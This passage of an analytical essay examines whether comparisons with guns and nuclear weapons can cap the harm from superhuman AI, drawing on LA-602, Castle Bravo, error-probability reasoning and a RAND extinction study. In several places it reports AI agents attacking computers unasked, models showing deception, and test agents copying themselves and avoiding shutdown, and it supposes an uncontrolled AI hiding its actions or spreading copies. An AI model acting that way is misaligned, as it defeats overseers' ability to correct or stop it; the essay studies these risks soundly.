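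They had other arguments in case this one failed. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have to be far larger than any the United States was considering, with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, the escaping light would collide with electrons and carry off still more of their energy, which would quench the reaction. They also looked for fuels they might have missed. Hydrogen is rare in dry air, for example, but a large explosion over an ocean could raise clouds of steam, so they checked hydrogen nuclei too and found that these would not add much to the gains.

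Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were still cautious. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes them as saying that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". They ended the Los Alamos report by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and some of its quantities had no good experimental basis.

They also noted that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still be catastrophic worldwide, because it would shock the ground and contaminate the air with radioactivity. So even if the argument is perfect, it rules out only one way for a bomb to cause a global disaster. An upper limit on the total harm would need a similar argument for every other way. Such a limit would be very hard to establish for a superhuman general AI, which could presumably choose among many ways of doing harm, including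 some that people haven't thought of.

### The reaction that the designers of Castle Bravo left out

Eight years later, physicists from the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of a bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of 6 million tons of TNT and thought it would fall between 4 and 8 million, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The bomb yielded 15 million tons, making it 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

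The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fast neutrons from the explosion also split the lithium-7, producing a great deal of extra tritium. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would do almost nothing. They understood nuclear physics well enough, but they left this reaction out of their model.

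The Castle Bravo designers' maximum of 8 million tons was also derived from a mechanism, and the true yield was almost double that, at 15 million tons. An error that large, a factor of about 1.9, would have exceeded the smallest safety factor in LA-602, which was 1.6. But the designers were trying to predict the yield, so they used their best estimates. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to show that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so they chose a value for each uncertain number that made ignition more likely, and they had further arguments in case the calculation was wrong. An upper limit has to be calculated from such pessimistic values, because a best estimate will sometimes be too low.

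In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares the two cases and is glad that physicists got the lithium calculation wrong rather than the other one. He sees Castle Bravo as an example of a danger in nature that people didn't understand until too late. He worries mainly that AI far beyond human ability would find many more such dangers, much faster than people could prepare defences. He calls some of his models heuristic and accepts that well-informed people disagree about the risk. But if there are unknown dangers left to find, an upper limit based on known dangers will be too low.

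### Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Anyone who gives a very low probability for a disaster is relying on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes this into account. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

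A safety report provides only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is correct. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 100. The possibility that the argument is wrong then adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, to the total chance of disaster. That makes the total about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the report. Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for both the chance that the argument is wrong and the chance of disaster if it is, and get a total of about one in a million.

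In both examples, the total would be about the same even if the report had given the chance of disaster as one in a trillion or zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses this point against a physicist who said in a talk that the probability of a particle collider creating a black hole that destroyed the Earth was below 10^(−40). The chance that he had made a mistake somewhere was vastly greater.

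A one in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible errors into errors of model, theory and calculation. Castle Bravo was an error of model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within. An error of calculation, a mismatch between imperial and metric units, caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

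Small chances of error can add up over many steps. Physicists at Brookhaven, in New York State, considered whether their collider might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%, far higher than the risk being estimated.

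The analysis did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before anyone published the problem. A corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so in this case the mistake had not hidden a danger.

If a report puts a risk at one in a billion and is mistaken, the true risk is probably higher, because there is very little room below that figure and a great deal above it. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. They also argue that the formula wouldn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They say that nobody can describe how a dropped pencil would cause such a disaster,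 and that keeping hold of it seems just as likely to cause one.

The formula's weakness is that it requires a guess at P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part to estimate. In the example above, the answer is the product of two guesses. So the formula can't provide the true risk. It shows only that an extremely low figure isn't credible without good reason to trust the argument behind it.

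Independent arguments can supply that reason. If a second argument for safety also has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and its errors are unrelated to the first's, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. If the risk of disaster when both fail is still one in 100, the total risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 100 million. The physicists who studied the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. Several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they kept no charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

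Setting an upper limit on harm amounts to saying that the probability of any greater harm is zero. The weapon argument bases this claim on one analogy. Suppose, for illustration, that the analogy has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, there is a 1 in 100 chance that AI does more harm than the worst weapon. The probability of such harm is then 1 in 1,000. That is much too high to ignore if the harm is a nuclear war or worse. Someone who is more confident in the analogy will get a lower number, but they need to explain why they are confident.

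### Choosing what to compare AI with

The weapon argument also depends on choosing weapons as the *reference class*, the group of past cases that resemble the new one, and its defenders rarely justify this choice. Forecasters often begin by asking how often the outcome in question happened in such a group, which tends to work well when it is obvious which group the new case belongs to. But a superhuman general AI would be a new technology, a product, and perhaps something like a new intelligent species, and each of these classes has a very different history.

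Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried a range of reference classes to see how much the choice matters. His starting estimates for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 run from one in 10,000 to one in six. His starting estimates for the share of humanity's present resources that such AI would come to control run from 5% to 60%. He describes the work as rough and full of judgment calls.

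Some of Freitas-Groff's highest figures come from treating AI as a new and more intelligent species. When humans first arrived on a continent, many of its large animals soon died out, including 67% of them in one of his cases. His lowest figures come from treating AI as another thing people have said could end humanity, such as an asteroid or a nearby supernova. In that class, the highest estimate for fifty years is 0.056%. He lists reasons to doubt both comparisons, including that humans may have driven animals extinct in ways that an AI would not, and that asteroids don't pursue goals.

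Even past inventions, which most people would probably consider the most natural class, don't give a clear answer. No invention has caused human extinction, but Freitas-Groff does not want to conclude that the risk is zero, so he uses a standard statistical rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n inventions without an extinction, the rule gives 0.5/(n + 1), which is about 6% for 7 dangerous inventions and about 0.6% for 80. So the estimate depends on whether dynamite and the machine gun count as two inventions or one. He counted both single inventions and broad categories, and his estimates for this class run from 0.6% to 6.3%.

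Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff thinks comparing classes is still useful, because some are more plausible than others and the comparison shows which one a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. That seems right, and people who choose weapons as their class need to explain why a system that could plan and do research belongs with guns and bombs rather than with inventors or new species.

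Even the best reference class would give only a probability. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that extinction would need events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, so a list of past cases cannot include extinction or show that it is impossible.

### What a sound upper limit needs

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called on AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superhuman system before they release one, as physicists calculated the chance of igniting the air before the first atomic test, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Whether it comes from a calculation of that kind or from a comparison with weapons, a sound upper limit on the harm from AI needs:

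- a unit and a scope, such as deaths in a single event or in a century;
- a mechanism that stops the harm at that level, and evidence that it would work on an AI as well as on the weapon;
- a serious search for other ways of causing the harm, since a limit on one of them is not a limit on the total;
- uncertain quantities set at the dangerous end of their range, with a margin larger than the errors that experts have made in similar work;
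- a second argument that doesn't share the weak points of the first, and an estimate of the chance that both are wrong.

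## Whether what limits a weapon also limits an AI

A comparison with weapons gives an upper limit on an AI's harm only if whatever limits the weapon's harm would also limit the AI's. People who make the comparison rarely say what limits the weapon. There are six main candidates: a person has to decide to fire, the materials are scarce and easy to detect, each weapon works only a limited number of times, weapons don't copy or improve themselves, weapons don't adapt to defences, and threats can deter the weapons' owners.

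Some limits on weapons cap the worst that could happen, while others only make it unlikely. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that the world had about a billion guns in 2017. If guns kill a quarter of a million people a year, that is one death a year for every 4,000 guns. The rate is this low because very few people with guns shoot anyone, and that could change. There is a gun for every eight people alive, so no physical limit keeps the rate down. The number of nuclear warheads, by contrast, caps how many nuclear explosions even the most reckless governments could cause in one war. Because restraint can fail, an upper limit on harm needs a cap of that sort.

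### A person has to decide to fire

A gun fires when someone pulls the trigger. Launching a nuclear weapon requires an order from a national leader, crews who carry it out and, in many cases, a code that unlocks the warhead. The people involved can refuse. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

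A gunman decides on each shot, but someone who gives a general AI a long task may decide only once, leaving the AI to choose most of the steps. Some of those steps could do harm that the person never considered, as when AI agents broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best reply. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect controlling it to become a growing share of people's jobs. They argue that organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, a robot is told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it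 down and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system real power.

This reply is weakest against a system that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch deception. If they are right, loss of control is unlikely. But their argument is about how organisations will probably behave, and it does not bound the harm if an organisation hands over control too early.

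Even when a person makes the final decision, AI can affect it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon but is making people more likely to start one.

### The materials are scarce and easy to detect

This limit barely applies to guns. Japan has some of the world's strictest gun laws, but in 2022 a man there killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had built.

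The difficulty of getting the material greatly limits who can build nuclear weapons. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs. Weapon makers usually raise that share to about 90%, which takes thousands of centrifuges. The centrifuges scatter unique particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, as Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The difficulty of getting the material is one reason only nine states have nuclear weapons after eighty years.

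Supporters of the comparison can reply that advanced AI needs scarce inputs too. According to GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, training an advanced system requires tens of thousands of highly advanced chips, which nobody can acquire or use inconspicuously. Governments can count the chips and keep them from particular buyers. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, reports that some steps in the chip supply chain have only 1 to 3 companies. By comparison, the products that nuclear exporters control because they have both civilian and military uses have 6 to 59 manufacturers each.

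Large data centres are also hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of a campus that can draw 960 megawatts, roughly the output of a large reactor, from the nuclear plant next to it. Baker thinks inspectors could account for chips much as they do for uranium, although he knows of no obvious AI equivalent to the particles from centrifuges.

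So in one respect AI may be easier to control than the bomb. But the limit applies mainly to training, which produces a model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

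A common rule of thumb shows how much less. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has N weights and its developer trains it on D tokens, then roughly

training the model = 6 × N × D operations

generating one token = 2 × N operations

The first divided by the second is 3 × D, so training takes as much computing as generating that many tokens. If D is 15 trillion, that is 45 trillion tokens, or about as much text as several hundred million books. Someone who stole the weights and wanted only a few thousand books' worth of output would need a tiny fraction of the computing the developer used for training.

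Theft is a realistic worry. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a scenario in which a state steals the weights of a powerful American model, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that AI projects fall far short of the security needed to prevent this. Some developers also publish their weights, after which nobody can recall them. By contrast, someone who steals a bomb design still has to get the uranium. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) thinks AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but differs mainly in how fast it spreads.

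Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. But this limit weakens over time, because hardware gets cheaper and developers find ways to do the same training with less of it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may affect who gets a capability and when, rather than whether anyone ever gets it. They want society to use the delay to prepare. That could be very valuable, but a delay doesn't set an upper limit on the harm an AI could eventually do.

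### Each weapon works a limited number of times

A warhead explodes only once, and arsenals are finite and countable, which is partly why the famine modellers could estimate the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. A gun can last for decades, so the harm from a single shooting is limited by the ammunition, the shooter's stamina and how soon the police arrive.

Running a program doesn't use it up, but chips limit how many copies can run at once. Suppose the model in the example above took 90 days to train. In another 90 days, the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.8 million a second. If one copy produces 50 tokens a second, that is enough for more than 100,000 copies running continuously. The real number would probably be lower, because chips tend to do less useful work per second when generating text than when training. A thief with one five-hundredth as many chips could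 run about 200 copies.

That is a severe restriction on the thief, but we can't use it to estimate deaths. We can estimate a warhead's damage from its yield and target, whereas 200 copies of a superhuman researcher could cause anything from no harm to a great deal, depending on what they found out and who or what carried out their plans.

A program can also afford to fail. If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

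1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success and 5,000 have a chance of over 99%. Terrorists with one stolen warhead would get one attempt. However, this calculation overstates the AI's chances because it treats the attempts as independent. Defenders learn from failed attacks, and copies of one system are likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Many kinds of attack also use up money or materials each time.

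### Weapons don't copy or improve themselves

Guns and bombs can't copy themselves or design better versions of themselves. People who compare AI with these weapons have left out infectious disease, the one kind of weapon that copies itself. Gates had disease in mind when he spoke of a billion deaths.

Current AI systems can copy themselves in tests. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, gives AI agents command-line tasks and scores how far they get in copying themselves and staying active. It cites earlier experiments in which agents tried to copy themselves, avoided shutdown, and set off chains of copies that made further copies. Agents built on more capable models tended to get further. The researchers supplied the tools in these tests. In the outside world, a system would also need chips to run on, and people would have to miss it or be unable to remove it. Still, the experiments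 are enough to show that this limit on weapons doesn't apply to AI.

Improvement matters more for the size of the harm. A superhuman general AI would by definition be better than the best humans at research, including research on weapons and on AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that superintelligence would be more than one new weapon, because its owner could use it to invent later weapons much faster. They suggest it might produce a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, sensors that locate every nuclear submarine, or missile defences good enough to remove an enemy's ability to strike back. They add that some of the possibilities cannot be foreseen today.

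These are speculations, and some may be physically impossible or take decades. But the weapon argument has a problem that doesn't depend on any particular one of them, because the harm an inventor can do includes the harm done with its inventions. Using the worst known weapon to bound the harm from a superhuman researcher would require showing that no worse weapon can be invented.

Shortages may limit improvement. Makrehchi proposes a test in which AI stays bounded as long as computing power, energy and data remain scarce. That seems right, and experiments in the physical world also take time. But showing that AI has some limit doesn't show that it would do no more harm than a nuclear war.

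### Weapons don't adapt to defences

A bullet can't steer around a bulletproof vest, and a warhead can't make a new plan if an interceptor approaches. Their owners can adapt, but governments take years to design and build new missiles.

Nuclear warheads never change course in response to defences, but this limit has reduced the danger from them less than one might expect, because the defences are poor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, describes missile defences as at best partially effective and says they provoke the other side into building more offensive weapons. A country under attack today could not rely on them.

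A general AI could presumably examine a defence, notice why an attack had failed and try something else within minutes. But defenders can use AI too, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it often helps them more than attackers, since people who run a computer system can use it to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor also want defences that work whether or not the attacker used AI, placed where an attack has to pass, such as email filters against fraud and checks on orders for the materials of a biological weapon.

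*The Dangers of LLMs* (2026), a post about large language models on the forum LessWrong, agrees about computer security. But it argues that defenders fixed thousands of weaknesses before anyone could exploit them only because the developer tightly controlled early access to the model. According to the post, attackers will probably benefit more in other fields, since starting a plague is easier than curing one.

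Whether defenders can keep up with attackers seems to depend on the field and on who gets the best AI systems first. The defenders' AI would also have to act in their interests. If people lose control of the most capable systems, they may have no equally capable ones left to defend them.

### Threats can deter the owner

You can deter an attacker only if you can identify them, they have something to lose, and they believe you would carry out your threat. Most gun owners meet these conditions, so the prospect of prison can deter them. But it does nothing to prevent suicides, which are the majority of American gun deaths, and little to stop a mass shooter who expects to die.

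Nuclear-armed states have cities and leaders to lose, and they can usually tell where a missile came from. Under *mutual assured destruction*, neither side attacks, because the other could still destroy it in return. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though it is hard to say how much of that is due to deterrence and how much to luck.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar balance is forming around AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals could secretly interfere with the training, launch cyberattacks or bomb the data centres. Since every state knows this, none should make the attempt. They think the leading powers are already in this position, but that keeping it stable will take measures such as clear warnings about what would provoke an attack and enough openness for rivals to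 see what is happening in data centres.

A country that deters attack with nuclear weapons can wait until it is sure it has been attacked before retaliating, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before the dangerous AI system is finished. It must recognise the danger in time and have a target it can still hit. Sabotage therefore suits a project in one enormous data centre much better than a finished model with copies in several countries.

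Terrorists would be harder to deter than states. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, writes that a lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. If AI supplies the missing expertise, deterrence would have to prevent attacks that a lack of expertise prevents now. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting weights and having companies block harmful uses, rather than relying on deterrence.

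It is unclear what would deter an AI that people no longer controlled. Threatening to shut it down would deter it only if that would defeat its goals. But then it would also have a reason to hide what it was doing, or to put copies of itself where nobody could shut them down.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Despite these differences, the comparison with nuclear weapons still has some use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case for governing AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then followed up the references of those she selected. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear case, and excluded any that barely discussed nuclear history or theory or that made no recommendations.

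The 43 works cover four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, security and strategy between states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. They generally justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, can transform society, have civilian and military uses, and affect the balance of power. The differences they list are mostly practical. AI is software, it is developing unusually fast, private companies lead the work, and inspectors would find it hard to monitor. There is also less agreement about its dangers than there was about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

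Hatz's main finding is that much of this research doesn't need AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. It uses the nuclear case in three other ways:

- **As a source of concepts.** Mutual Assured AI Malfunction borrows from mutual assured destruction, and working out where the two differ makes the idea more precise.
- **As a source of warnings.** In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to lock in American dominance. AI proposals that lock in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Soviet spies also got secrets out of the wartime bomb project, which suggests that an AI developer shouldn't count on secrecy to give it time for safety work.
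- **As a reason to consider bold proposals.** Statesmen once seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, so a similar plan for AI chips isn't unthinkable.

Hatz selected works that had already found lessons in the nuclear case, so her review is better evidence that the comparison can be useful than that it rarely misleads. But her distinction helps in judging the weapon argument. Suppose two technologies are alike in nine respects and differ in a tenth. A warning drawn from the first technology and based on one of the nine still applies to the second, but an upper limit on harm doesn't if the tenth is what limited the harm from the first. Setting a limit therefore requires a close similarity that the other uses don't.

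The comparison also risks circular reasoning. Hatz reports that writers often choose the nuclear case because the scale of its potential harm makes it the most relevant precedent for a technology that might cause a global catastrophe. They start by assuming that AI could do harm on that scale, so their choice is not evidence that AI could do no more.

### Other comparisons that critics prefer

In *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's centre for international security, Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack (2024) object to the statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, because they think it encourages the kind of all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. They compare AI instead to nuclear winter, a disruption that spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. They point to disinformation, political polarisation and fake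 media, which are already doing damage without any superhuman machine.

Their essay was meant to calm talk of sudden doom, but the comparison they prefer makes it harder to set an upper limit on the harm from AI. In the modelled full-scale nuclear war, famine threatens far more people than the explosions kill. If AI does harm in a similar way, its immediate effects will be a poor guide to the total. The comparison concerns how the harm spreads, not its size, so it gives us no reason to expect billions of deaths from disinformation.

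Narayanan and Kapoor think accidents with AI should be compared with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. States raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race to build nuclear power. The harm from a reactor accident falls mostly on the country that allowed it, and public anger in many countries held the industry back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a country that is careless with AI to suffer most of the consequences itself, which gives it a reason to be careful. They leave military AI out of the comparison and discuss deliberate misuse separately.

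This is a good argument against assuming that competition must make every country reckless, but a weaker one for a limit on harm. Fallout from the Chernobyl accident in 1986 reached much of Europe, and a faulty AI product could be in use in a hundred countries on the day the fault appears. Unlike a reactor, an AI also might not stay where its builders put it.

*The Dangers of LLMs* compares different AI systems to different weapons. It likens current language models to machine guns, which mostly strengthen governments and large organisations at first, because they get them first and can afford the most. Later the guns spread, and small groups become more destructive without becoming much better at defending themselves. In this comparison, machine guns are limited by stronger weapons. A few machine guns are enough to attack a building, but they can't hold off a tank, and a tank can't hold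 off an air strike.

In the same scheme, general AI corresponds to the atom bomb, because the atom bomb changed existing ideas about power, while machine guns fit into them. This seems more sensible than comparing all AI to one weapon, and it explains how someone could be right that today's chatbots resemble guns but wrong about later systems. But it doesn't set an upper limit on harm either. A stronger force in someone else's hands can restrain a machine gun, but there may be no force stronger than a superhuman general AI. The scheme also places superintelligence beyond general AI, so the atom bomb is in the middle of the scale.

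### Which limits carry over

The table shows whether each limit holds for guns, nuclear weapons and a superhuman general AI. If a limit doesn't hold for AI, one reason to expect less harm is missing, but AI won't necessarily do more harm than the weapon.

| Limit | Guns | Nuclear weapons | Superhuman general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person has to decide to fire | Holds | Holds | Fails: after one instruction, the system may choose harmful steps itself |
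| The materials are scarce and easy to detect | Fails | Holds | Partly holds: strong for training, weak for running copied weights |
| Each weapon works a limited number of times | Partly holds: bullets run out, but guns last | Holds | Partly holds: chips limit how many copies run at once, but use doesn't exhaust them |
| It doesn't copy or improve itself | Holds | Holds | Fails: current systems copy themselves in tests, and a superhuman one could do research |
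| It doesn't adapt to defences | Holds | Holds, but the defences are poor | Fails: only defences that adapt as quickly would make up for this |
| Threats can deter the owner | Partly holds | Partly holds: no use in war since 1945, but no guarantee | Partly holds: plausible for states, doubtful for terrorists, unknown for an AI that nobody controls |

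## Testing the limit against known means of killing

Most of what limits a weapon would limit a superhuman general AI only partly or not at all. There may still be a limit, because eight billion people might be too many and too scattered for anything to kill them all. The fullest test of that idea is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND. They took three known means of mass killing and examined what would stop an AI from using each one to kill everybody.

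Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He says that he and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started as sceptics, and that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than doom from AI.

### The hypothesis and what it leaves out

The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, a claim that a single convincing scenario would disprove. They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have.

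That gives the study an advantage over much of the debate. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, as complaining that predictions of doom can't be proved or disproved, and so resemble religious arguments. More recently, the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Vermeer's similar complaint that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

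But the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend. If a scenario might well kill everyone but the team can't tell whether it would, the hypothesis still stands. The Los Alamos physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the air instead assumed the more dangerous answer wherever they were unsure.

The team also chose to test only for extinction, not for a global catastrophe or the collapse of society, and they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. This keeps the question clear, but even if the hypothesis held completely, it would set a very high upper limit on harm, since an event that killed all but 10,000 people would still fall within it.

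Some of their colleagues worry about outcomes that the test can't measure. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux describes a slow loss of the institutions and agency that people need to live meaningful lives. Jonathan Welburn's worst case is the collapse of a whole social system, with harm that could last for generations.

### Nuclear weapons

The team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes with long quotations from the report. A government might deliberately give AI a part in the decision to launch. An AI might deceive the people who make that decision with false messages about an enemy's intentions or faked technical data. Or it might gain control of the weapons without permission.

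For the question of extinction, it hardly matters which of these happens, because the team assumed the worst result. They imagined an AI launching all of the 12,000-plus warheads that the nine nuclear states own, and considered three ways in which that could kill people:

- The explosions could not hit everyone, because people live in too many places.
- Fallout could not make all the world's usable farmland radioactive, because there are too few warheads.
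- Smoke would block sunlight and cause famine. But even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team concluded that some people would survive and might rebuild. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a sound upper limit, because it has a mechanism and the team exaggerated the danger by assuming that every warhead would be fired, including retired ones. Their conclusion also fits the famine model discussed earlier, in which about 1.4 billion people would still have enough to eat after a full-scale war.

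Others who have studied the question mostly agree. Ladish's *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* put the chance that a full-scale war would kill everyone at less than 1%, at a time when the world had about 14,000 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* is much more alarming and compares a nuclear winter to the mass extinction that ended the dinosaurs, but it predicts that *most* humans would die of famine. It conflicts with the RAND team's comparison with the asteroid, but not necessarily with their conclusion that there would be survivors.

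The limit depends on how many weapons exist. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told The Debrief that today's weapons probably could not cause extinction, but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that would if it wanted to. Ladish likewise warns that the risk could rise if states deployed many more warheads or changed their design. So the limit holds for an AI that seizes the existing weapons, but it might not hold for one that could get a government to build others.

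### Disease

The team took a different view of pandemics. They began with some simple arithmetic:

survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

If a disease infected all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99% of them, about 820,000 would survive. According to Scientific American, a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 people alive, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, and no known plague has come close to that.

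The formula also shows that how many people a disease infects matters as much as how deadly it is. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave 82 million survivors if 1% of the world's population never caught it.

The team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality, and that AI could help to spread them quickly around the world. They thought the main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they heard about the outbreak. An AI would have to find and kill these people too, while the power stations and data centres it ran on were losing their staff. The team expected most of that infrastructure to shut down.

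They could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out, so their answer provides no upper limit. The obstacle they identified would set a limit only if it held for every isolated community, and they had no argument that it would.

Scientists also disagree about how much AI would help with the earlier steps. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a working pathogen is like building a Lego model without the instructions, where one misplaced piece can bring down the whole thing. He added that drug design would be easy if biology were more forgiving. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, said people already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much more capable one might trick somebody into making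 a dangerous virus.

Xing's point is a good reason to expect most attempts to fail, especially those by amateurs. But how hard people find the work is weak evidence of how hard a superhuman general AI would find it. Larsen offers no evidence beyond saying that the scenario is easy to imagine.

### Deliberate heating of the climate

The team did not think that speeding up ordinary global warming would cause extinction. People would move to wherever they could still live, even to the poles.

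The team reached a different conclusion about deliberately heating the Earth. Some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and industry can produce them in large quantities. The team calculated that releasing a smaller weight of these gases than the world's annual plastic production would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The Sociable quotes the team as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

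They did not declare the hypothesis false, because it was about AI and they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental. Somebody would have to produce chemicals on an enormous scale and hide the purpose and effects from international monitors. There is some reason to think the monitors would notice. In 2018, scientists measuring the air reported that someone was making a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and they traced much of it to one region. But the extra emissions had by then continued for about five years.

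This case matters more for the weapon argument than the team's cautious wording suggests. In the first two cases, humanity survives because people are scattered, so what kills people in a city doesn't reach those on an island. Being scattered doesn't help if the whole planet becomes too hot. If the team's calculation is right, at least one known means of killing has no built-in limit that would leave survivors, whether or not AI is involved.

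Defenders of the weapon argument usually set H, the most harm they think AI can do, at the death toll of a nuclear war, which would leave survivors. The RAND team's findings imply that H should be the whole human population. It might then be true that AI can do no worse than the worst known means, but this would reassure nobody because the limit would allow for human extinction.

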